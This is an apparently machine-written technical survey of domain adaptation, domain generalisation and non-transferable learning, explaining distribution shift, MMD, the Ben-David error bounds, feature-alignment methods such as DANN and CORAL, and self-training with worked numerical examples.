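# Domain adaptation, domain generalisation and the deliberate restriction of model transfer: opposite aims and their consequences for robustness

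## Domains, distribution shift and the two aims

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation are branches of machine learning that study how models perform on data unlike their training data. A classifier trained on one hospital's scans often performs worse on another hospital's, and researchers in both fields look for training methods that limit this drop in performance. Non-transferable learning (NTL) is a newer line of work with the opposite aim of training a model to perform well on permitted data and badly on other data.

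Digit recognition is the usual small example for domain adaptation, domain generalisation and the restriction of transfer. MNIST consists of handwritten digits on a plain background, MNIST-M of the same digits mixed with random colour patches, and SVHN of house numbers cut from street photographs. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports results for VGG-11, a standard image classifier, trained on MNIST without any attempt to help or hinder transfer. Averaged over three runs, it correctly classified 98.9% of MNIST test digits, 57.4% of MNIST-M and 33.3% of SVHN, where guessing would give about 10%. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, but this earlier exposure to colour images did not close the gap.

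Transfer also depends on direction. Training on MNIST-M and testing on MNIST gave 97.0% accuracy, against 57.4% the other way round. A blank background is probably an easy case for a network that can pick out digits from coloured clutter, whereas a network trained on blank backgrounds has never had to ignore clutter. Training on SVHN gave only 52.0% on MNIST, but this result depends on the network as well as the data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used a different architecture and reported an error of 18.2% for the same pair, or 81.8% accuracy. For MNIST to SVHN, it gives an error of 71.3%, close to the result above.

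### What can change between two domains

*Domain Generalization in Vision*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, defines a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. In the datasets MNIST, MNIST-M and SVHN, x is an image and y is a digit from 0 to 9. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is a different domain on which the aim is either to raise accuracy or to lower it. Most work on either aim assumes that the source and target share a label space (the set of possible labels), as these three datasets do.

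Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between source and target. This distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or p(y)p(x|y), and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

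Label shift is a change in how common each label is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August from X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but the same evidence now makes it more likely. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of other people cough, then a cough indicates pneumonia in about 0.9% of cases at a prevalence of 0.1%, and in about 32% at a prevalence of 5%. A model that still uses the August prevalence will underestimate the probability of pneumonia whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

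In concept shift, the input distribution p(x) stays the same but the conditional distribution of labels, p(y|x), changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over time, so the correct label for the same patient record can change.

These categories can overlap. Where the input fully determines the label, covariate shift and label shift can both hold, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. The shift between MNIST and MNIST-M also fits two categories. It is a covariate shift because a 7 on a coloured patch is still a 7. It is also what Xiao and Snoek call conditional shift, because the digits occur in the same proportions in both sets and only their appearance differs (p(y) stays the same and p(x|y) changes).

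Under covariate shift, the correct answer for each input stays the same, but the source data may not show what the answers are for new inputs, so transfer may not be possible. MNIST, for example, contains no coloured images from which a network could learn to read them. Lipton and colleagues make the general point that transfer is impossible without further assumptions, because source and target may have no inputs in common.

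According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, where people label images consistently. Changes in the relation between input and label are common in tables of economic or social data, where unrecorded variables affect the outcome. Most of the evidence on adaptation, generalisation and restriction comes from images, so it mainly concerns changes in the inputs.

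### What a network learns, and how to measure distance

The model can be treated as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor Φ turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called its features or representation, and a classifier Ω turns z into ten probabilities, one for each digit. The whole model is f(x) = Ω(Φ(x)). Where to divide the network is a matter of convention, but most methods for either aim act on z. If the features of a photographed 7 are close to those of a handwritten 7, the classifier will usually label the photograph correctly without having been trained on photographs. When training drives the two sets of features apart, the classifier has little basis for a correct label.

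Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n labelled examples and a loss ℓ that scores each prediction, ERM chooses the model that minimises the average

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

With several source domains, the trainer pools their data. The average loss over the sample estimates the expected loss on the distribution that produced the sample, but guarantees nothing about any other distribution. ERM produced the 98.9% and the 33.3% above, and it is the baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat.

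Two measures of difference recur in the methods. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)).

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and swapping them generally changes its value. If P puts all its weight on the true digit, the sum reduces to −log of the probability that the model gives that digit. A model that gives the true digit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 (in natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, which is harmless when minimising the loss but awkward when maximising it on a target domain.

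Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of samples, and so it can compare the features of two domains directly. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution, for instance gene-activity measurements from two laboratories. They define it as the largest gap between the two samples' averages that any function from a suitable class of smooth functions can produce. In practice one computes it from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two points are:

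MMD² = E k(x, x′) − 2 E k(x, y) + E k(y, y′),

where E denotes an average, x and x′ come from one domain, and y and y′ (points here, not labels) from the other. The formula weighs the similarity of points within each domain against their similarity across domains. With the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²), the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

Take two source points with features 0 and 1, and two target points with features 2 and 3. The average similarity within each pair, counting each point's similarity to itself, is (1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368)/4 = 0.684. The average across the pairs is (0.018 + 0.0001 + 0.368 + 0.018)/4 = 0.101. So MMD² = 0.684 − 0.202 + 0.684 ≈ 1.17. If the target points sit at 0 and 1 as well, the result is 0. If they move out to 10 and 11, it is 1.37, and moving them further makes practically no difference. With this kernel, then, MMD²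 levels off once the domains are well apart, and its ceiling is 2, which two domains approach when each shrinks to a single point far from the other. (Wang and colleagues use this same squared quantity and write it as MMD.)

The MMD formula doesn't use labels. If source 3s have feature 0 and source 8s have feature 1, and these features are swapped in the target, the MMD is zero and the classifier gets every target digit wrong.

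### Who holds which data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes learning problems by the data available to the trainer. Problems of deliberately restricting model transfer can be classified in the same way.

| Task | Data during training | Data after training | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source, usually unlabelled target | None needed | High accuracy on the target |
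| Source-free domain adaptation | Labelled source | Unlabelled target set, before use; no source data | High accuracy on the target |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled source | Unlabelled target inputs, as they arrive | High accuracy on the target |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from one or more sources | None | High accuracy on unseen domains |
| Target-specified NTL | Labelled source, usually labelled target | None needed | High accuracy on the source, low on the target |
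| Source-only NTL | Labelled source, plus artificial domains made from it | None needed | High accuracy on the source, low everywhere else |

The first four rows are ordered by when each setting needs target data, from during training to never. Adaptation needs them during training, when they are often not yet available. Source-free adaptation needs them only after the model has been trained, and it suits cases where the model's owner withholds the source data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues list bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons for withholding them. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses the term "source-data-free" for this setting. Test-time adaptation also removes the separate adaptation stage, since the model adapts while it predicts. Domain generalisation uses no target data.

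Researchers who study restricting model transfer describe their two settings as opposites of older ones. In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, Hong, Shen and Liu call target-specified non-transferable learning (NTL) an "anti-task" to domain adaptation, because the trainer knows the target in both. They contrast source-only NTL with domain generalisation, where the target is unknown. In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) say more broadly that techniques for improving transfer can generally be reversed to prevent it.

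This seems right as a description of the aims, but the table shows a mismatch in the means. Adaptation usually has no target labels, which is much of what makes it hard. Most target-specified NTL methods use target labels, since the direct way to make a model wrong on the target is to penalise it for correct predictions. Success is also defined more narrowly for an adapted model, which must predict the one correct digit out of ten, than for a restricted model, which can predict any of the other nine.

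Third-party domains have the same classes but are neither the source nor the target of NTL training. For example, SVHN is a third-party domain if a trainer permits MNIST and blocks MNIST-M. Ideally, target-specified NTL would leave accuracy on third-party domains the same as after ordinary training, while source-only NTL is supposed to lower it.

### Where the aims came from

Better transfer is useful because models often fail on new data. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier for images of people scored 99.6% on the dataset it was trained on and 11.8% on another.

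Domain generalisation has been studied as a separate problem since 2011, when Blanchard, Lee and Scott published *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They wanted to automate the sorting of blood cells, which pathologists did by hand for each patient. Cell measurements vary from patient to patient, and labelling some of every new patient's cells would defeat the purpose. They therefore treated each patient as a domain, training on 10 patients and testing on 25 others. Even in this early study, the simple baseline of fitting one classifier to the pooled training patients was hard to beat. It misclassified 2.32% of the new patients' cells, compared with 2.29% for their method.

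Their predictor used the new patient's unlabelled cells to make its predictions, which makes it close to what is now called test-time adaptation. A later statement of the problem by Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) still excludes only labelled data from the new domain. The table uses Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's stricter rule, which allows no target data of any kind during training.

Restriction began as a way to protect property. Wang and colleagues introduced NTL in 2021 for owners of models that had been expensive to train. The first of its two intended uses is proving ownership. The owner trains the model to fail on images that carry a faint, secret patch and to work normally on the rest. If a suspected copy also fails on patched images, that is evidence that it came from the owner's model, because the patch hardly affects an ordinary model.

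The second use is licensing by type of data. Earlier schemes encrypted a model's parameters with a key, which controls who can run the model but not what data they run it on. With NTL, the owner can reverse the role of the patch so that the model works only on source images that carry it. The NTL paper also suggests a use unrelated to protecting property, in which a company could train a recommendation system on adults' data and keep it from working for teenagers.

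Preventing misuse has since become a separate motive for restricting transfer. *SOPHON* (2024) describes a method that modifies a pretrained model before release to make it hard for others to adapt to improper tasks. Hong, Xiang and Liu extend the idea to language models, with harmless queries as the source domain and harmful ones as the target. A restriction meant to prevent misuse has to hold even if someone retrains the model to get around it.

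The word "robustness" therefore refers to two properties. Shift robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its data change. The MNIST classifier's drop to 33.3% accuracy on SVHN is a failure of shift robustness. Restriction robustness is how well a block on transfer holds when someone trains the model further.

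## How the distance between domains limits transfer

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two domains does not by itself predict a classifier's accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem that much later work on adaptation uses to connect distance with accuracy. It covers tasks with two labels, such as deciding whether or not a digit is a 7. Let H be the set of classifiers from which training can choose, and let εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) be the shares of source and target inputs that a classifier h gets wrong. Then for every h in H,

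εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error εₛ(h) comes from labelled data. The distance d(S, T) is the HΔH-divergence. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these fractions across all pairs, so it lies between 0 and 2. At a value of 0.4, some pair might disagree on 10% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, and no pair would show a larger difference.

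The last term, λ, is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, so training on source data is unlikely to produce a good target classifier.

If the source error is 0.05, the divergence 0.4 and λ 0.03, the target error is at most 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.28.

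The proof compares h with h*. Suppose that h* is wrong on 1% of source inputs and 2% of target inputs, which gives the λ of 0.03. Wherever h and h* disagree, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5% + 1% = 6% of source inputs. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement can be at most 20 points higher on the target, or 26%. And h can be wrong on a target input only if h* is wrong there too or the two disagree, which limits its target error to 26% + 2% = 28%. In symbols, with ε(h, h*) for the rate of disagreement,

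εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(h*) + εₜ(h, h*)
≤ εₜ(h*) + εₛ(h, h*) + ½ d
≤ εₜ(h*) + εₛ(h*) + εₛ(h) + ½ d.

The first and last steps use the triangle inequality for classification error.

A simpler version of the theorem uses the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. Nobody can estimate this quantity accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that no classifier in H would respond to. The HΔH-divergence avoids both problems. To estimate it, one marks source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, then looks for the classifier that best separates them among those that output 1 exactly where two members of H disagree. If the best separator gets 40% of each domain wrong, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4. This estimate requires no target labels, but computing λ requires them.

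The theorem adds a further term for the sampling error in this estimate. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 (the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way), this term is about 0.57 with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain and 95% confidence. With a million inputs from each, it falls to about 0.07. Deep networks have far higher VC dimensions, so for them the bound seldom gives a useful number and serves mainly as a guide to which factors matter.

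### When no method can adapt

The bound applies even to a classifier trained on source data alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that methods that also use unlabelled target data still need both a small d and a small λ, even under covariate shift, where each input keeps its correct label.

In an example with small d, the source inputs lie at the odd multiples of a small step along a line, all with label 0, and the target inputs lie at the even multiples. H contains the threshold classifiers, which output 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right. Two such classifiers differ on an interval, and every interval contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so d is small. The target labels may be all 0 or all 1. The trainer receives the same data in both cases, so any method produces the same classifier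 in both, and each of its outputs on the target is wrong in one of them. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case the method has an error rate of 50% or more at least half of the time.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds, but only because the two domains share no inputs, so no input's label can differ between them. The same argument from two indistinguishable worlds applies when λ is small and d is large.

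These theorems show that adaptation can be guaranteed to succeed only if the distance between the domains is small. It may still succeed in a given case when the distance is large, because each proof uses a labelling chosen to make the method fail.

### Matching features and conflicting labels

The bound suggests improving transfer by choosing features that look alike in both domains while keeping the source error low, which is the idea behind adversarial alignment. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment makes transfer fail on a problem that was easy without it.

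In a simple example, the source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on every input in both domains, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly from 0 to 1, which makes any distance between them zero. But the source label is now 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, and the target labels are the reverse. Any classifier is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one domain, so its source and target errors add up to 1, and reducing one increases the other. The 2010 bound still holds for the shifted features, but λ has risen from 0 to 1.

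Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved in general that fixing a feature extractor never increases the divergence and never lowers λ. Without target labels, one can measure only the change in divergence.

Even when good shared features exist, training may produce bad ones. In an example by Johansson and colleagues, inputs have two coordinates, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target, but each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains. A model that keeps only the second coordinate is always right in both domains, while one that keeps only the first, and predicts 1 when it is negative, is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. Both models have zero source error and zero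 distance between source and target features, so a method that minimises these two quantities could produce either one.

When the labels occur in different proportions, perfect alignment always has a cost. Suppose half of the source inputs and a tenth of the target inputs have label 1, and the features have the same distribution in both domains. A classifier on these features then answers 1 equally often in both. If it answers 1 for half of the inputs, it is wrong on at least 40% of the target. If it answers 1 for a tenth of them, it is wrong on at least 40% of the source, and any rate in between divides the same 40 points between the two. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general inequality, which also covers features that match only partly:

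εₛ(h) + εₜ(h) ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))².

The inequality applies whenever the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which lies between 0 and 1. Its square is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. For proportions of one half and one tenth, the label distance is about 0.38. With identical features, the inequality then guarantees a combined error of at least 7%, far less than the 40% from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their inequality can be loose. In their example on the real line, the labels occur in the same proportions in both domains, so the inequality gives a lower bound of 0, while the true combined error is 1.

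They also trained a small network with adversarial alignment on four pairs of datasets drawn from MNIST, SVHN and USPS (scanned postal digits). Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The digits occur in different proportions in the three datasets, so one would expect such a fall from the inequality. Another kind of over-training could also cause it, although runs on artificially unbalanced data showed a similar pattern.

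*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which align features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ". This seems too strong for small differences. If a class makes up 50% of one domain and 45% of the other, perfect alignment means a combined error of at least 5 percentage points, but alignment may well reduce error by more than that.

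### Does a large distance stop transfer?

Some NTL methods raise the MMD between source and target features, on the reasoning that a classifier fails on features far from those it was trained on. The 2010 bound doesn't support this reasoning, because it limits the target error only from above. A large distance permits a large error without causing one. Exchanging source and target in the proof gives a limit from below as well,

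εₜ(h) ≥ εₛ(h) − ½ d(S, T) − λ,

but this limit falls as d grows. In the numerical example, the target error lies between 0 and 0.28. With d at its maximum of 2, it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

A large distance between domains does not always harm transfer. Suppose that in both domains every 3 has feature 0 and every 8 has feature 1, and that a second coordinate is 0 for every source image and 10 for every target image. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right on every image in both domains. With the Gaussian kernel and equal numbers of 3s and 8s, however, adding the second coordinate raises MMD² from 0 to 1.37, the same value as when the target points in the earlier example moved to 10 and 11. The HΔH-divergence reaches its maximum of 2 if H contains a classifier that labels every image 3 and another that labels an image 8 only when its second coordinate exceeds 5,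 because these two agree on every source image and disagree on every target image.

Ordinary training may not find that classifier. The second coordinate is 0 throughout the source data, so in a linear classifier its weight has no effect on the source loss, and gradient descent leaves the weight at its initial value. Transfer is perfect if that value is zero, but if it is large, multiplying it by the target coordinate of 10 may push every target image into one class. The outcome depends on how the classifier uses the coordinate, which the distance between domains does not measure. A trainer who wants to block transfer reliably therefore has to make the classifier respond to the domain.

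Distance does matter for restriction in a weaker sense. For a source error of 0.05 and a target error of 0.9, the bound requires ½ d + λ to be at least 0.85. If λ is 0.03, meaning that some classifier on the features would do well on both domains, d must be at least 1.64. The two domains' features must then lie far apart before another classifier can succeed on the source and fail on the target. But a trainer can raise λ instead of increasing the distance. In the shifted example of Zhao and colleagues, λ is 1 and the distance is zero, yet a classifier with a perfect source score misclassifies the entire target.

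Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two cases with the same large distance between domains and opposite outcomes. For illustration, suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. The best threshold classifier for the source predicts 1 up to 0.7 and 0 above it, and is wrong on 10% of source inputs. On the target, it is wrong on every input if the true label is 1 and right on every input if the true label is 0. The divergence is 1.8 in both cases because it depends only on the inputs.

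They used the two cases to criticise re-weighting, an adaptation method that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target. Re-weighting fixes the source-trained classifier in the case where it fails but ruins it in the case where it succeeds, and unlabelled data are not enough to tell which case applies.

MMD can even rank two adaptation problems in the wrong order of difficulty. Johansson and colleagues constructed one pair of domains in which the source data cover the target's whole range, though in different proportions, and another in which part of the target lies outside the source's range. Only the first pair allows reliable learning from source labels, but its MMD was larger. They proposed a measure of how much of the target falls where source data are scarce. This measure is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

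### Measuring transferability directly

Since distance does not reliably predict failure, one can measure errors instead. In *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) call a source transferable to a target if every classifier that is nearly the best for the source is also nearly the best for the target. A classifier's excess error on a domain is its error minus the lowest error achievable there. Their transfer measure is the largest value, among the near-best source classifiers, of excess error on the target minus excess error on the source. Computing it requires target labels, so it can be used for evaluation but not for training when the target is unknown.

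By this definition, a model can transfer well between very different domains. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the label is 1 for inputs from −1 to 0 and −1 for inputs from 0 to 1. The source has 10% of its inputs below 0 and the target has 90%. A classifier with its cut-off at −0.05 instead of 0 is wrong on 0.5% of the source and 4.5% of the target. Despite the different proportions, any cut-off that is nearly right for one domain is nearly right for the other.

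The definition still describes a worst case. In the example with the extra domain coordinate, the source is transferable if H excludes classifiers that use the coordinate, but not if H includes them, because some of them score perfectly on the source and fail on the target. A large transfer measure means that at least one classifier does well on the source and badly on the target, but ordinary training may not pick it.

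Zhang and colleagues searched for such classifiers on several image benchmarks, including PACS, which consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They kept a trained model's features fixed and adjusted its final classifier, within a set distance of the original parameters, to widen the gap in loss between domains. For a PACS model trained with Mixup, which blends training images, they found a nearby classifier with almost the same source accuracy but a target accuracy more than 30% lower. Models trained with CORAL, which aligns feature statistics across domains, were more robust to these adjustments. The search can only disprove transferability, since failing to find a bad classifier doesn't mean that none exists.

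This finding is also relevant to restriction. A trainer who wants source accuracy without target accuracy may need to change an ordinary model only slightly. But the good classifier is then also close to the restricted one, so there is some reason to doubt that the restriction would last.

### Guarantees over many domains

In domain generalisation the target is unknown, so there is no distance to estimate. One solution is to treat domains as random draws from a distribution over domains, in the way that ordinary learning theory treats examples. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, used this assumption to bound the expected error on a new domain. With n training domains and m examples in each, the bound is the average training loss plus two kinds of terms. One kind measures how well the class of models can fit random labels, and the other allows for chance in the sample. Of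 the chance terms, one shrinks with the total number of examples, mn, but the other depends only on the number of domains:

3 √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ sets the confidence level. At δ = 0.05, this term is about 2.35 for three training domains, 0.41 for a hundred and 0.13 for a thousand. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so with three training domains, as in the usual PACS experiments, the guarantee is empty however many images each domain has.

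Li and colleagues also bounded how far ordinary training (ERM) falls short of the best available model. For typical model classes, the bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√(mn) plus 1/√n. They argue that a new method has a theoretical advantage over ERM only if it achieves a faster rate or its models provably extrapolate to new domains, and that such a proof would probably need further assumptions about how the data are generated.

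A model with a low average error across domains can still have a high error on some of them. If the average is 10% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a standard inequality that Li and colleagues use shows that the error on a new domain is below 25% with 90% confidence, and below about 60% with 99% confidence.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, asked how many examples each domain needs. The requirement is a fixed number plus a part that falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains. For a loss between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the falling part is about 200 examples per domain with three domains and 60 with ten. Zheng's bound guarantees the tolerance on the training domains only when the full requirement is met, but learning may succeed with fewer examples.

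Zheng does not assume that new domains come from the same distribution over domains as the training ones, so the bound for new domains includes a distance between source and target that more training data cannot reduce. This term can be large. It adds 0.57 to the bound if the average Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.1 for both of the quantities that Zheng compares. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026), also by Zheng, studies training with a penalty on model complexity and arrives at a similar term. Li and colleagues have no such term because they rely on their assumption about random draws instead.

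Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, keep the random draws but add a geometry, in which the distance between two domains depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Their domain-level chance term shrinks as the number of domains grows, as the features vary less between domains, and as the curvature of the feature space increases. They varied the number of source domains from one to six on PACS and two other benchmarks. The gap between target error and source training error narrowed in most cases as they added domains, but showed no clear trend for two target domains, photographs in PACS and clip art in Office-Home. These results are fairly weak support for the theory, because the six-domain condition mixed feature statistics from pairs of existing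 domains instead of adding new ones, and because the gap can also narrow when the training error rises.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, aim to keep the error below a threshold, such as 30%, on all but a small share of domains. This goal is stricter than a low average error, since a classifier with an average error of 25% could be perfect on three quarters of the domains and wrong on every input in the rest. Dwork and colleagues assume only that some classifier in H stays below the threshold by a margin α on every domain. Their training method minimises the highest error across the training domains.

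The number of training domains required depends on the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains that H shatters. H shatters a set if, however the set is divided into two groups, some classifier in H stays below the threshold by the margin on the first group and exceeds the threshold on the second. The dimension gives upper and lower bounds on the number of training domains, and these bounds match up to logarithmic factors. It never exceeds a constant times v log(1/α), where v is the VC dimension of H, and some families of domains reach that order. If all the domains are close under a modified form of the divergence in the 2010 bound, the dimension is 1.

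If the hypothesis class H shatters a set of domains, a trainer could in principle allow transfer to any subset of them and block it to the rest, because H contains a classifier that works on that subset and fails on the other domains. A class rich enough to allow this also requires more training domains for generalisation.

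## Domain adaptation by learning features the domains share

Most methods of unsupervised domain adaptation (adaptation without target labels) follow the 2010 error bound and train one network for a low source error and similar features in both domains. The training loss usually has the form

source classification loss + w × distance between source and target features,

where w is a weight that the trainer chooses. With w = 0, this is ordinary training (ERM). If w is very large, the loss favours a network that gives every image the same features, which makes the distance zero and classification impossible. Alignment methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance. Other methods drop the distance and train on the model's own predictions for target images.

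### Matching the statistics of features

Long, Cao, Wang and Jordan introduced DAN (deep adaptation network) in 2015. It uses the MMD to measure the distance between the domains' features. Each training step draws a batch of images from each domain, computes their features and the squared MMD between the two batches, and adjusts the feature extractor Φ to lower both the MMD and the source loss. DAN applies this penalty to several of the last layers and combines kernels of different widths. A single narrow kernel would give almost no gradient for domains that start far apart, because the MMD levels off at large distances.

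CORAL (correlation alignment), by Sun and Saenko, compares the domains' covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tests a version that also compares the means. CORAL is simple to compute but misses some differences that the MMD detects. Suppose a feature is −1 for half the source images and 1 for the other half. In the target, it is 0 for three quarters of the images, −2 for an eighth and 2 for an eighth. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains, so the CORAL penalty is zero, even though the feature never takes the same value in both.

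Both methods assume that once the feature distributions match, examples with the same features have the same label. The loss doesn't enforce this for the target domain, so the 3s in one domain can still get the same features as the 8s in the other.

### Training against a domain classifier

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, replaced the fixed distance with a second classifier D, which learns to tell from an image's features which domain the image comes from. They and others developed the method further in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), and its usual name is DANN. With Ω as the classifier that predicts labels, the objective is

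E = L_label(Φ, Ω) − w · L_domain(Φ, D).

Training adjusts Φ and Ω to minimise E and adjusts D to maximise it. Because of the minus sign, maximising E over D makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising E over Φ produces features that make D as inaccurate as possible. If the features carry no information about the domain, D's lowest possible loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which it reaches by outputting a probability of 0.5 for every image.

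A gradient-reversal layer between Φ and D lets ordinary gradient descent handle both goals at once. It leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −w on the backward pass.

Suppose each image has one feature z, with source images at 0 and target images at 2, and D gives the probability of "target" as 1/(1 + exp(1 − z)). For a target image this probability is 0.73, and the gradient of the domain loss with respect to z is −0.27. Ordinary descent would increase z, making the image easier to recognise as a target image. If the gradient's sign is reversed, with w = 1 and a step size of 0.1, z falls from 2 to 1.973 for a target image and rises from 0 to 0.027 for a source image. In a real network, the step moves the features indirectly, by changing the weights of Φ. D then retrains on the new features, and the process repeats. Without the reversal, as Ganin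 and Lempitsky point out, training would drive the domains apart.

Ganin and Lempitsky justify the method by assuming covariate shift, under which matching the features across domains should make target accuracy equal to source accuracy. But the assumption has to hold for the features, and the example by Zhao and colleagues shows that it can hold for the images and still fail for the features.

The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports a related objection, that a single domain classifier compares whole domains and ignores the clusters within them. CDAN, a later variant, therefore gives the domain classifier the model's class predictions along with the features, so that it can compare, for example, 3s in one domain with 3s in the other. These predictions may be wrong for target images, so CDAN needs a model that already classifies many of them correctly.

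Label shift, a change in class proportions between domains, is a problem for alignment of any kind. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 adaptation methods for fixed features on simulated data with known shifts. One of them, MapOT, uses optimal transport, which moves the source points onto the target points while keeping the total distance as small as possible. MapOT raised accuracy from 66% to 82% when the appearance of the classes changed, matching training on labelled target data, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when only the class proportions changed. In digit recognition, for example, if half of the source points and a tenth of the target points are 3s, four fifths of the source 3s have to land on target points of other classes. CORAL showed the same pattern less strongly, raising accuracy from 66% to 76% in the first case and lowering it from 85% to 70%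 in the second.

### Training on the model's own predictions

In self-training, a model trained on the source domain predicts labels for the target images, then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. Usually only the confident predictions are kept. This works if most of the pseudo-labels are right and the errors are scattered. An ordinary MNIST model classifies only a third of SVHN digits correctly, so two thirds of its pseudo-labels would be wrong if all of them were used. A confidence threshold helps only if confidence still indicates accuracy on the target domain. If the model confidently classifies most 7s as 1s, self-training reinforces the mistake.

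FixMatch and Noisy Student, two widely used forms of self-training, add data augmentation. FixMatch takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict that label for a heavily altered copy, updating the labels with every batch. In Noisy Student, a fully trained model labels the whole target set, a new model trains on the result, and the cycle repeats.

SHOT, by Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), is the standard example of source-free adaptation. The source model's classifier Ω stays frozen, and only the feature extractor Φ changes, so target features have to move into the regions that Ω already assigns to each class. SHOT drives this movement partly by information maximisation. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, write the quantity to be maximised as

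IM = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. The second term rewards confident predictions, and the first rewards using all the classes. Take two images and two classes. If the model confidently puts the images in different classes, IM is 0.69. If it confidently puts both in the same class, IM is 0, so the objective discourages collapse to one class.

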